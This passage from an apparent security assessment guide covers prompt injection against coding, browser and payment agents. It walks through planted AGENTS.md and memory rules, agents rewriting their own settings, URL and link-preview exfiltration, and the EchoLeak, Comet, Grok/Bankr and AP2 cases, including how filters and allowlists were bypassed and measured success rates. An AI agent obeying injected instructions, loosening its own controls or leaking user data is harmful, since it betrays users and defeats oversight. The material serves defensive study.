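| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest in general. The harness automatically loads only the file with the rule about the key. The agent had to decide to open the other two files, and usually did. GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is also misleading, because the model accepted the instruction but failed to carry it out. The clearest pattern is that the newer model from each company always refused to copy a private key but usually installed an outdated package, which looks like routine setup.

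Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, got agents to store a rule much more often. A user gave the agent a document and asked a question about it. The document contained a request to remember a rule for later, such as adding a certain account to every new calendar event. Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent that runs on the user's machine, stored the rule in 62% to 78% of trials, depending on the model.

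The two results aren't necessarily in conflict. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek and Qwen models, while Gadgil and colleagues used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang's attack also targeted memory, where an agent is supposed to note what users want, and its rule read as if the user had written it. Results also varied by format, with Claude Code storing the rule in 91% of trials with plain text, 62% with PDFs and 48% with images. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text enters the task directly, while an agent must open a PDF or an image with a tool and is more likely to distrust what the tool returns. The example agent fetches customer email through a tool, so the lower figures are probably the better guide, but even they are high. With a warning in the prompt, agents stored fewer rules in many settings, but the warning gave little protection once a rule was in memory.

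Attackers have other ways to reach these files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package made a change to Claude Code's machine-wide memory that affected every project and survived a restart. Anthropic patched that route in version 2.1.50. Tenable describes a real worm that adds instructions to agents' rule files so that the instructions load in every conversation.

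### The agent's own settings

An agent's settings determine which actions need approval, which tool servers the harness starts, and where the harness sends model requests. An agent that can write to these settings can, if hijacked, remove the controls meant to limit it. Paperclip's agents had this problem because they could edit a field that held a server command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes another case, CVE-2025-53773, in which a hijacked agent could change its own settings and then run code. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025, and the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates it 7.8 out of 10 (High).

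One agent may also be able to change another agent's settings. Developers often use several coding agents on the same project, and each keeps some of its configuration in the project folder. A firm that protects its main agent's settings may still be exposed through a second agent that a developer tried once and left installed.

Asking users whether they trust a folder when the agent starts protects them less than it seems to. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI apply that approval to all later changes to the folder's files, and that all three vendors closed Mindgard's reports about this behavior.

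In October 2026, a real attack combined an instruction file with a change of settings. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. Nobody at the customer knew how the file had got there. Forever showed with a working version that a website can save a file to that folder without a click, but it didn't establish that the customer's file arrived that way.

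When Forever's researchers started Codex in a folder with the attacker's file and gave it any task, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project.

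Claude Code was harder to attack, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. The file asked the agent to change its settings so that its requests went to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code made the change in about half the attempts. Each request carried the user's login token, so the researchers could take over the account without running any code on the machine. A settings file can therefore be as useful to an attacker as a startup file, even if no command in it ever runs.

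The attack requires the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the instruction file only if the user has worked in that folder before. Forever says that about half of its customers have someone who runs a coding agent there. The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is true of reading the file, but the agent doesn't need to be able to rewrite its own settings, and a harness that refused such edits would have stopped the attack from spreading to other projects.

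### The product being built

A coding agent mainly produces software that other people will run. If an attacker gets malicious code into a release, it runs on customers' computers with their permissions, where the limits on the agent don't apply. Cline's users faced this risk when an attack on the agent that sorted bug reports opened a path to Cline's production releases.

A tampered release can spread quickly. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a malicious version of Anthropic's extension for code editors that appeared on an open marketplace on 29 October. It let the attacker log in to the developer's machine. Cursor, whose users install extensions from that marketplace, said the version was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 people. No one has reported that an agent wrote it, but an agent that can change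 a product's code and start a release could expose a firm's customers to the same kind of attack.

To use this route, an attacker has to get the code past tests and reviewers. A missing check for invalid input may be harder to notice than a backdoor because it looks like an ordinary oversight. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, 2026) tested whether an instruction file could lead agents to leave out such checks. For each of 12 types of weakness, they wrote a mild and a forceful version of a file that presented the checks as bad engineering. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two other models then completed 36 programming tasks with and without the files.

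The files had little measurable effect. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. With one run per task, a difference of fewer than six tasks could be chance, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 10 points, though probably not a very large one.

This result seems at odds with the private-key experiment, in which Haiku followed the planted rule in 80% of attempts. Both the models and the instructions differ, however. Gadgil and colleagues supplied the exact lines to add, and NVIDIA specified a five-minute pause. A general recommendation to write less defensive code leaves the model to decide where to apply it, and models already omit some checks without being told to. The evidence so far suggests that attackers can use an instruction file to insert particular code more reliably than to weaken all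 of an agent's code.

Reviewers can't rely on the agent to tell them about the file. Claude Code mentioned it in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one case explained that it had left out checks because of the file. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never open. In 18 sessions the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in only four of those sessions' final messages. Recognizing the attack didn't reliably protect the code. Compared with the run without the file, three of those 18 solutions became insecure and two became secure.

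### The delay between writing and effect

After a hijacked agent writes a file, the attack depends on events the agent doesn't control, and each additional requirement lowers the attacker's chances. A developer may delete the file, a colleague may reject the change, or the program meant to read it may not be installed. When the agent runs a shell command instead, it sees the result at once and can correct a mistake.

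Waiting also helps the attacker, because the right task may not come up until later. The trials by Huang and colleagues let us compare immediate and delayed attacks. They measured how often the attack leaked data in the session in which the agent read the document, how often the agent stored the rule, and how often a stored rule leaked data in a new session. The last column below estimates the success rate of the whole delayed attack by multiplying the second and third rates. This estimate assumes that every new-session trial began with the rule already in memory, which fits the figures, since the third rate is sometimes higher than the second.

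| Agent and model | Leak in the same session | Rule stored | Stored rule leaks data later | Whole delayed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38% | 70% | 93% | 64% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 69% | 83% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3-Max | 6% | 62% | 70% | 43% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 76% | 76% | 57% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
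| OpenClaw, Qwen3-Max | 43% | 68% | 31% | 21% |

The delayed attack succeeded less often than the immediate one on OpenClaw, but more often on Claude Code with all three models. In the first session the user had only asked a question, so sending an email or creating a calendar event would have been out of place. In the later session the user asked for such an action, and the malicious rule only had to add to it. An assessor who sees an agent read a malicious document and do nothing unusual therefore can't conclude that the attack failed.

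A written file also remains after the agent is closed, even if someone deletes the comment that caused the hijack. A model that recognizes the attack may still leave the malicious rule in place. In a sequence of sessions with the private-key rule, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to follow the rule every time but never removed it from the file, where a weaker model might read it later. The two OpenAI models usually deleted the rule and wrote a security rule in its place.

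The effects can even grow in later sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-reading code in 60% of first sessions and in 100% of later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code already being in one of the project's files by the later session, which made the model less likely to treat it as suspicious.

The delay makes an attack hard to trace, because the log from the time of the harm contains only ordinary actions, such as a developer opening a terminal. In NVIDIA's demonstration, Git didn't track the AGENTS.md file, so the pause would normally appear in the submitted change without the instructions that caused it. Agents can also obscure where an instruction came from by copying it between files. GPT-5.2 copied the instruction about the outdated package from a notes file into AGENTS.md, apparently to tidy up. Anyone who later checked who had added that line would find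 the agent's edit. To trace such an attack, the firm needs a record of which session wrote each file and what the agent had read by then.

### Sorting the example agent's files

If the example firm removed the shell, its agent could still write to all of the firm's repositories. The assessor sorts the locations in those repositories by what happens to a file after the agent writes it there.

| Location | Class | Who acts on it, and when | Rights the attacker would gain |
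|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and icons | Inert | Nobody; people only look at them | None |
| Editor settings and hooks | Executed by others | A developer's editor or agent, when someone opens the folder or a turn ends | The developer's account |
| Test files | Executed by others | A developer or the build server, at the next test run | The developer's account, or the build server's |
| List of required packages | Executed by others | The package manager, at the next installation | The same |
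| Build script | Executed by others | The build server, at the next build | The build server's, perhaps including the right to publish releases |
| Product code, and the installation script in an older repository | Executed by others | Customers, when they install or use the product | The customer's account |
| AGENTS.md | Read as instructions | The agent, at the start of every session | All of the agent's tools, including refunds |
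| Setup notes and other documentation | Read as instructions | The agent, when it works on the project | The same |
| Agent settings kept in the repository | Executed by others | The harness, when it starts | Whatever the new settings allow |

Few kinds of file are inert. Documentation was inert a few years ago, when only people read it, but an agent that sets up a project from its documentation will carry out the steps written there. The list of required packages contains only names and version numbers, but changing one of them can bring a stranger's code onto the machine.

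The entry for AGENTS.md matters most because it connects the firm's two kinds of work, fixing bugs and answering customers. On Monday, a comment on a bug report might lead the agent to add a rule about refunds to that file. The agent can't use the rule while it fixes the bug, but the firm loads all its tools in every session, so the rule would be in the context when the agent answers customers on Tuesday.

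A colleague has to approve changes to the main repository, which should catch some of these edits before other people receive them. But build servers commonly run the tests on a proposed change to show the reviewer whether they pass, so a malicious test file can run before anyone has approved it. NVIDIA mentions such automated checks as a possible way for an attacker to execute code.

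## Web requests, messages and browser control

An agent that can't run commands or write files can still leak data, because reading a web page means sending a request to a server. Any request whose address or content the model chooses can carry private data to a place an attacker can read, which security researchers call exfiltration.

Suppose the example firm removes the shell and repository tools and leaves only the fetch tool. A request for a page includes the page's full web address, which the server usually records. If a hijacked model adds a customer's phone number to an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the number in the server's log. The page doesn't have to exist, and the firm's own records show only that the agent tried to read a page.

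The attacker needs private data within the agent's reach, a destination the attacker can observe, and a way to get the data there. The private data can be anything in the agent's context or anything the agent can bring into it with another tool. The destination and the way to reach it depend on the channel.

| Channel | Destination the attacker can observe | How the data gets there | In the example agent |
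|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching an address or loading an image | The log of a server the attacker runs | The model writes the data into the address | The fetch tool accepts any address |
| Sending a message | An inbox the attacker reads, or a server that a link in the message points to | The model writes the text, the attachments or the link | The email tool accepts any recipient |
| Writing to a shared place | A public repository, comment thread or document | The model puts the data in a file, comment or post | The repository token also covers any repository that outsiders can read |

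### Fetching an address or loading an image

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that such a request can happen in the background, for instance when software loads an image or previews a link. An assistant may therefore leak data even without any tools, if displaying its replies can trigger requests. For example, if the model can write an image's address into its answer, the user's browser sends a request to that address when it displays the answer.

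EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Copilot couldn't send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes the attack his team at Aim Security built. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put sensitive information from its context into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sends that information to the attacker when it loads the image.

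Aim's researchers got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a content security policy, which limits the domains a page can load images from. The policy failed because a Microsoft service on the list of allowed domains fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted only an approved domain, and the service passed the data to the attacker. An assessor who finds an allowlist of domains should check whether any service on it forwards requests.

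Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many common workplace topics in one long message. This worked for various questions, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, so the flaw is evidence that a widely used product was open to attack, but not that anyone stole data through it.

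It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. Microsoft may have added that setting with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral write that its patches reportedly introduced such options. They also recommend marking outside text so that the model treats it as having no authority. That could make a hijack less likely, but it relies on the model to respect the marking. Preventing the chat window from loading images from addresses the model had written would close this route even when the model followed the attacker's instructions.

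OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks the company sees developed against ChatGPT try to make the assistant pass secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that the model usually refuses. It reproduces an email that outside researchers used in a 2025 test. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and contained instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research into that day's email. The instructions arrived by email but the data was to leave by another route, so an assessor has to consider more than the matching exit route for each entry channel.

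OpenAI's defence checks each address before ChatGPT loads it automatically. A separate crawler (a program that explores the web as a search engine does) records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations, and ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the crawler has already seen it. An address that contains a user's phone number is unlikely to be in those records, so ChatGPT either tries another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

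This check is stronger than judging a site's reputation because it covers the part of the address that would carry the secret. But an agent's choice among permitted addresses can still reveal a little information, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses. The same article warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and might leave it out of a new feature. A check on web addresses also doesn't cover other network traffic. OpenAI described its safeguard on 28 January 2026 but didn't finish closing the DNS leak in ChatGPT's code interpreter until 20 February. Willison had admired the design of Anthropic's web-fetch tool for preventing exfiltration, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it.

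A stricter option is to stop live requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode in which ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off or limits images in answers, connections to other services, and the feature that lets ChatGPT operate a browser. OpenAI introduced it for organizations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode blocks the leak even if the model is hijacked, but the user loses much of what makes an agent useful.

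### Sending a message

If the model fills in the recipient, a message is the simplest way to leak data, because the attacker can supply their own address. Restricting replies to the original sender prevents this, but an attacker who wrote the customer email still receives the reply. The firm therefore also has to prevent the agent from reading other customers' messages while it writes the reply.

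Even a message that only colleagues can read may leak data to an attacker outside the conversation. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) explains that chat services such as Slack and Discord open links in new messages to show a title and a picture. If a hijacked agent posts a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address, the chat service requests that address and sends the data to the attacker before anyone clicks.

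An agent that only answers its user through a chat app can have the same problem. The security company PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram. Developers can often turn link previews off, and Willison notes that Slack lets an app do this for the messages it posts. For each message tool, the assessor should record who can receive the message and which software opens its links on the way. For the example agent, that includes any mail filter that visits links to check them.

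### Writing where the attacker can read

In the third channel, the agent publishes the data on a site that both it and the attacker can use, so the attacker doesn't have to run a server or receive a message. GitHub's MCP server, one of Willison's examples of the lethal trifecta, made this possible.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrates the attack with Claude Desktop and Claude 4 Opus. A test user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so the researchers filed one with instructions for an agent. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, their plan to move to South America, and their salary.

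The server's tools worked as described, and the user's token allowed each call. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching its calls.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has opened the public repository then can't open a private one, so the attacker can still get it to write to the public repository but can't obtain private code. The demonstration includes no success rate, and Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the rule would stop this attack no matter how often the model followed the instructions in the issue.

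The rule wouldn't fully protect the example firm. It compares only calls to repository tools, so the agent could still read a customer's email and copy it into a public repository during the same session. An attacker could also download a published release of the firm's product and search it for a key that the agent left in a file.

### A logged-in browser

A browser agent clicks, types and reads pages as a person would. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to identify the account. The site normally can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the person's, so an agent using that browser has the user's permissions in every logged-in account. It can send messages, buy things and change account settings, even if its developer lists its capability only as "browses the web".

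Private data can also enter the context without the agent looking for it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, so it can see any personal data on the screen.

An attack on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, shows how an attacker can use these rights. Chaikin and Sahib disclosed it in August 2025 in *Agentic Browser Security*, written for Brave, a competing browser maker. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it. A user opened the page and asked Comet to summarize it.

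Comet read the comment and followed the instructions in it. It opened the user's Perplexity account page to find their email address, then started a new login, which made Perplexity send a one-time code to that address. The user was already logged in to Gmail, so Comet could open the message and read the code. It then posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

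The attack used the third channel, a shared place, with the agent posting from the user's own Reddit account. It also defeated the purpose of the login code, which is to prove that the person logging in controls the mailbox. Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which prevents one website's scripts from reading another website's pages, but it doesn't help here because the agent visits each site as the user and carries information between them.

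None of the actions after the first page had anything to do with a summary. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser needs to open someone's email to summarize a Reddit discussion. They recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and having the agent always ask before sensitive actions, such as sending an email.

Perplexity received the report on 25 July 2025 and made a first, incomplete fix two days later. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, but after publishing, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. They don't report how often the attack worked, but the repeated repairs suggest that Perplexity could stop particular versions of it and had trouble stopping it in general.

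A hijacked browser agent can cause harm without leaking anything. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on OpenAI's Atlas browser, using an attack found by a model that OpenAI had trained to search for them. A malicious email was in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attack requires only an open mailbox, with no need for private data or a destination the attacker can observe. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised people to use the agent logged out whenever a task doesn't require an account.

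### What browser-agent makers changed in 2026

OpenAI's products made more use of logins during 2026 and added more confirmations around them. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that the Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August and that its functions were moving to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app's browser keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's, but users can sign in to sites there too, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

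The change is clearest in ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that the browser didn't accept credentials, sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required one of these steps, the task stopped. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August. The user types the password into the form, which sends it directly to the remote browser, so the model never sees it. But the login persists for later tasks until it expires, according to the revised *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

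Hiding the password from the agent keeps a hijacked agent from revealing it, but doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account, because the site accepts the session cookie in place of the password. If a user signs in to their mailbox for one task on Monday, the mailbox may still be open when the agent reads a malicious page on Tuesday.

OpenAI's main controls are permission to open a site and confirmation of particular actions. By default, the cloud browser asks before visiting each new site. Users can turn this off, though OpenAI advises against it. Notebookcheck adds that bookings and payments need separate confirmation, even on an approved site. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes similar prompts for Codex, and suggests using Chrome only when a task needs the user's logins. The extension asks each time before reading the browsing history, which may contain internal addresses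 and search terms that a malicious page could get the agent to copy elsewhere.

Some websites now offer tools that an agent can call directly instead of clicking. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says these tools may expose functions that aren't otherwise on the page and create new risks of exfiltration and prompt injection. ChatGPT therefore asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site, and explains what it will send, where and why. This lets the user judge the actual transfer. When they approved the site, they couldn't have known what instructions the agent would later find on a page.

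In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, as reported in Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to hijack them. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the attacks on Claude in Chrome and Atlas could take over accounts and make purchases on Amazon. Zenity had reported the flaws in late 2025 and early 2026, and according to SecurityWeek they remained unpatched. OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, but its newer browsers also keep users signed in. Zenity's demonstrations didn't include the cloud browser, so they don't show whether its confirmations would have stopped the attacks.

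### The same task, logged in and logged out

Suppose a developer at the example firm asks a browser agent to summarize a public forum thread about the firm's product, and one of the posts contains an attacker's instructions. In the first case, the agent uses the developer's everyday browser, which is logged in to webmail, the forum, the code host and a shop. In the second, it uses a fresh browser without cookies, and the developer doesn't sign in to anything. In both cases in the table, the agent follows the instructions and no confirmation step stops it.

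| What the attacker wants | Logged in | Logged out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's email, including login codes | Open | Gone |
| Send email or post in the forum as the developer | Open | Gone |
| Read the firm's private repositories | Open | Gone |
| Change settings at the code host, such as who has access | Open, unless the site asks for the password again | Gone |
| Buy something with a saved card | Open | Gone |
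| Read internal pages that trust the firm's network | Open | Open if the browser runs on that network |
| Put text from the conversation into a web address or public form | Open | Open |
| Put a false claim in the summary | Open | Open |

The first five paths fail at the fourth condition because the browser no longer has authority over the target, although the model is just as easy to hijack. If Comet had been logged out of everything, it could still have read the Reddit comment and followed its instructions. But the account page wouldn't have shown an email address, Gmail would have required a password, and Reddit wouldn't have accepted the reply.

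An agent whose browser isn't logged in to anything can still leak text from the conversation by putting it into a web address. How much it can leak depends on what else it has loaded. There is little to steal if the developer has only asked for a summary of a public thread, but an agent that can also read the support mailbox through a separate tool can leak a customer's message. The assessor therefore has to check the agent's other tools and stored memory as well as the browser's cookies.

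A browser that starts logged out may also not stay that way. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies and logged in to an account only with specific approval. Each approval would have reopened the attack paths through that account. In the cloud browser, the agent stays logged in after the task, so those paths stay open. The user can't close them by visiting the website and signing out. According to Notebookcheck, the user instead has to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

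## Payments, wallets and refunds

A hijacked browser agent may be able to buy things with a saved card, but many agents spend money through a tool built for that purpose. A single valid call to a payment tool can be enough to cause the harm, whereas an attacker who runs a shell command usually still has to find something valuable and get it out. The example agent's refund tool can therefore be dangerous even though it can't read files or start programs.

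That call may also be final. A bank can sometimes reverse a card payment, but nobody can cancel a transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that once a wallet has signed and sent the transfer, recovery depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police.

### What the attacker has to control

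An attacker can profit from an agent's payment tool without breaking into the firm's systems, by influencing who receives the money, how much the agent sends, or which offer it accepts. The resulting payment must stay within any limits that apply.

An attacker can sometimes choose who receives a payment without hijacking the model. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) examines CoralOS, software through which one agent can hire another and pay it in cryptocurrency. Before paying, CoralOS requests a wallet address from the other agent's server and uses the address it receives without checking it. When the researchers ran the real code against a malicious server, it accepted the attacker's address as the payee. An assessor who checks only the parameters the model controls would miss this, so they should find out where every parameter of a payment tool comes from.

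An agent can send the wrong amount even when no one is attacking it. A stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for tokens worth about $320. The agent sent its entire holding of another token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) retells the incident, which the original reports treated as an error. A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss whatever the cause.

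Influence over an agent's choice is the hardest to notice, because every detail of the payment can be genuine. If someone influences a shopping agent to buy the more expensive of two suitable products, a real merchant still receives the advertised price for a real item.

### The Grok and Bankr transfer

Grok is an xAI chatbot that publicly answers posts on the social network X. Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency in response to plain-language requests, including posts addressed to its bot, Bankrbot. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent an attacker 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok.

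Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

Before the theft, Grok's wallet gained wider transfer rights through a Bankr club membership. The membership is an NFT, a unique token, and a wallet that holds one can do more. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the NFT to Grok's wallet, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified one there beforehand. If the attacker did give it, a stranger could widen the wallet's permissions without its owner doing anything.

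The attacker then posted a message on X that led Grok to reply with a transfer command addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot, which was monitoring public posts for commands, signed and sent the transfer because the command came from the account that controlled the wallet.

Bankrbot had the same weakness as Hardy's compiler. The command did come from Grok's account, but nothing checked who had caused Grok to post it, so anyone who could get Grok to post a suitable sentence could spend from the wallet. A list of Grok's declared tools might have included only posting replies on X, but Grok could also move money because Bankrbot treated those replies as commands.

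0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but that the block was lost when Bankr rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block. It also offers account owners restricted keys and a switch that stops the agent from acting on replies on X. These optional settings would probably not have protected Grok's wallet, since no one was managing it.

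Sources differ on the loss, partly because the token's price moved. CryptoSlate puts it at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto gives both about $150,000 and nearly $174,000. The blockchain security firm SlowMist calculated $174,570, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. Bankr said 80% of the funds were returned, and SlowMist gives 80% to 88%. Some accounts describe the unreturned money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders disputes this, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

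The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain. The other details come from press accounts, which draw largely on posts by Bankr and others on X. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the attacker's original message because it had been deleted. BitcoinWorld calls the wallet custodial, meaning that Bankr held the keys, but Bankr denies this. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* adds little independent support because its summary of the incident is marked as AI-generated.

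Two weeks later, on 19 May, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets in a second theft. Bankr promised to reimburse the victims. SlowMist's founder suspected that the same link between Grok and Bankrbot was the cause, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). But one victim thought the attacker had obtained the private keys in some other way, and Bankr warned users to check for malware. The cause was still unclear, so the second theft is weak evidence about agents.

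### Signed mandates in AP2

Bankrbot acted on a sentence in a public post. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, requires much stronger proof that a user has authorized a payment. It uses digitally signed records called mandates. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the record.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes how version 0.2 handles a purchase while the user is present. The shopping agent puts together a cart with the merchant, who signs the resulting checkout. The agent then gets the user's payment options from a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and drafts a checkout mandate, which authorizes the purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorizes the payment. A "trusted surface", a screen that no LLM controls, shows both to the user for approval. Both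 mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the signed checkout. If someone tries to use the payment mandate for a different checkout, the hashes don't match and the payment fails.

Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also lets an agent buy things after the user has left. The user first signs open mandates, which name the agent's key and set limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted merchants. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the user's limits before any money moves.

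These checks make it hard to forge or change an authorization. But the agent reads product descriptions and messages written by merchants before anyone signs, so the user may sign an accurate record of a purchase that an attacker has influenced.

### Attacks that leave the signature valid

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) describe a January test of prompt injection on an AP2 shopping system they had built from four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used synthetic data and the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, the agent never prioritized an irrelevant product. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

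In another ten trials, the user was the attacker and tried to get other customers' data by typing a request meant to make the agent ignore whose account it was serving. The agent exposed another customer's data in two trials and partly attempted to in three more.

With only ten trials per attack, the true rates could be quite different from the observed ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and about 6% to 51% for the data attack. The ranking figure also doesn't count purchases, since the user still had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong shoes.

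The August analysis by Aviv and colleagues covers many more attack routes but doesn't measure how often they work. It lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight of them high in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. For example, if a merchant and a shopping agent use the same tool server, an attacker who controls it can influence both sides of the sale. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers demonstrated the high-rated threats on their own system.

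Their rating averages a standard severity score with a score for features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. Misleading the agent before the mandates are signed scores as follows:

$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 7.2$$

The high band starts at 7.0. If the raters had given one of the ten agent features half a point less, the score would have been 6.9, which is medium. The list is therefore more useful for finding threats than for counting serious ones.

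In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman measured three attacks on AP2's own sample software (*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). All three used text a merchant had put in a product listing.

| What the merchant's text changed | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| The contents of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
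| The agent's choice between two genuine products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 trials |

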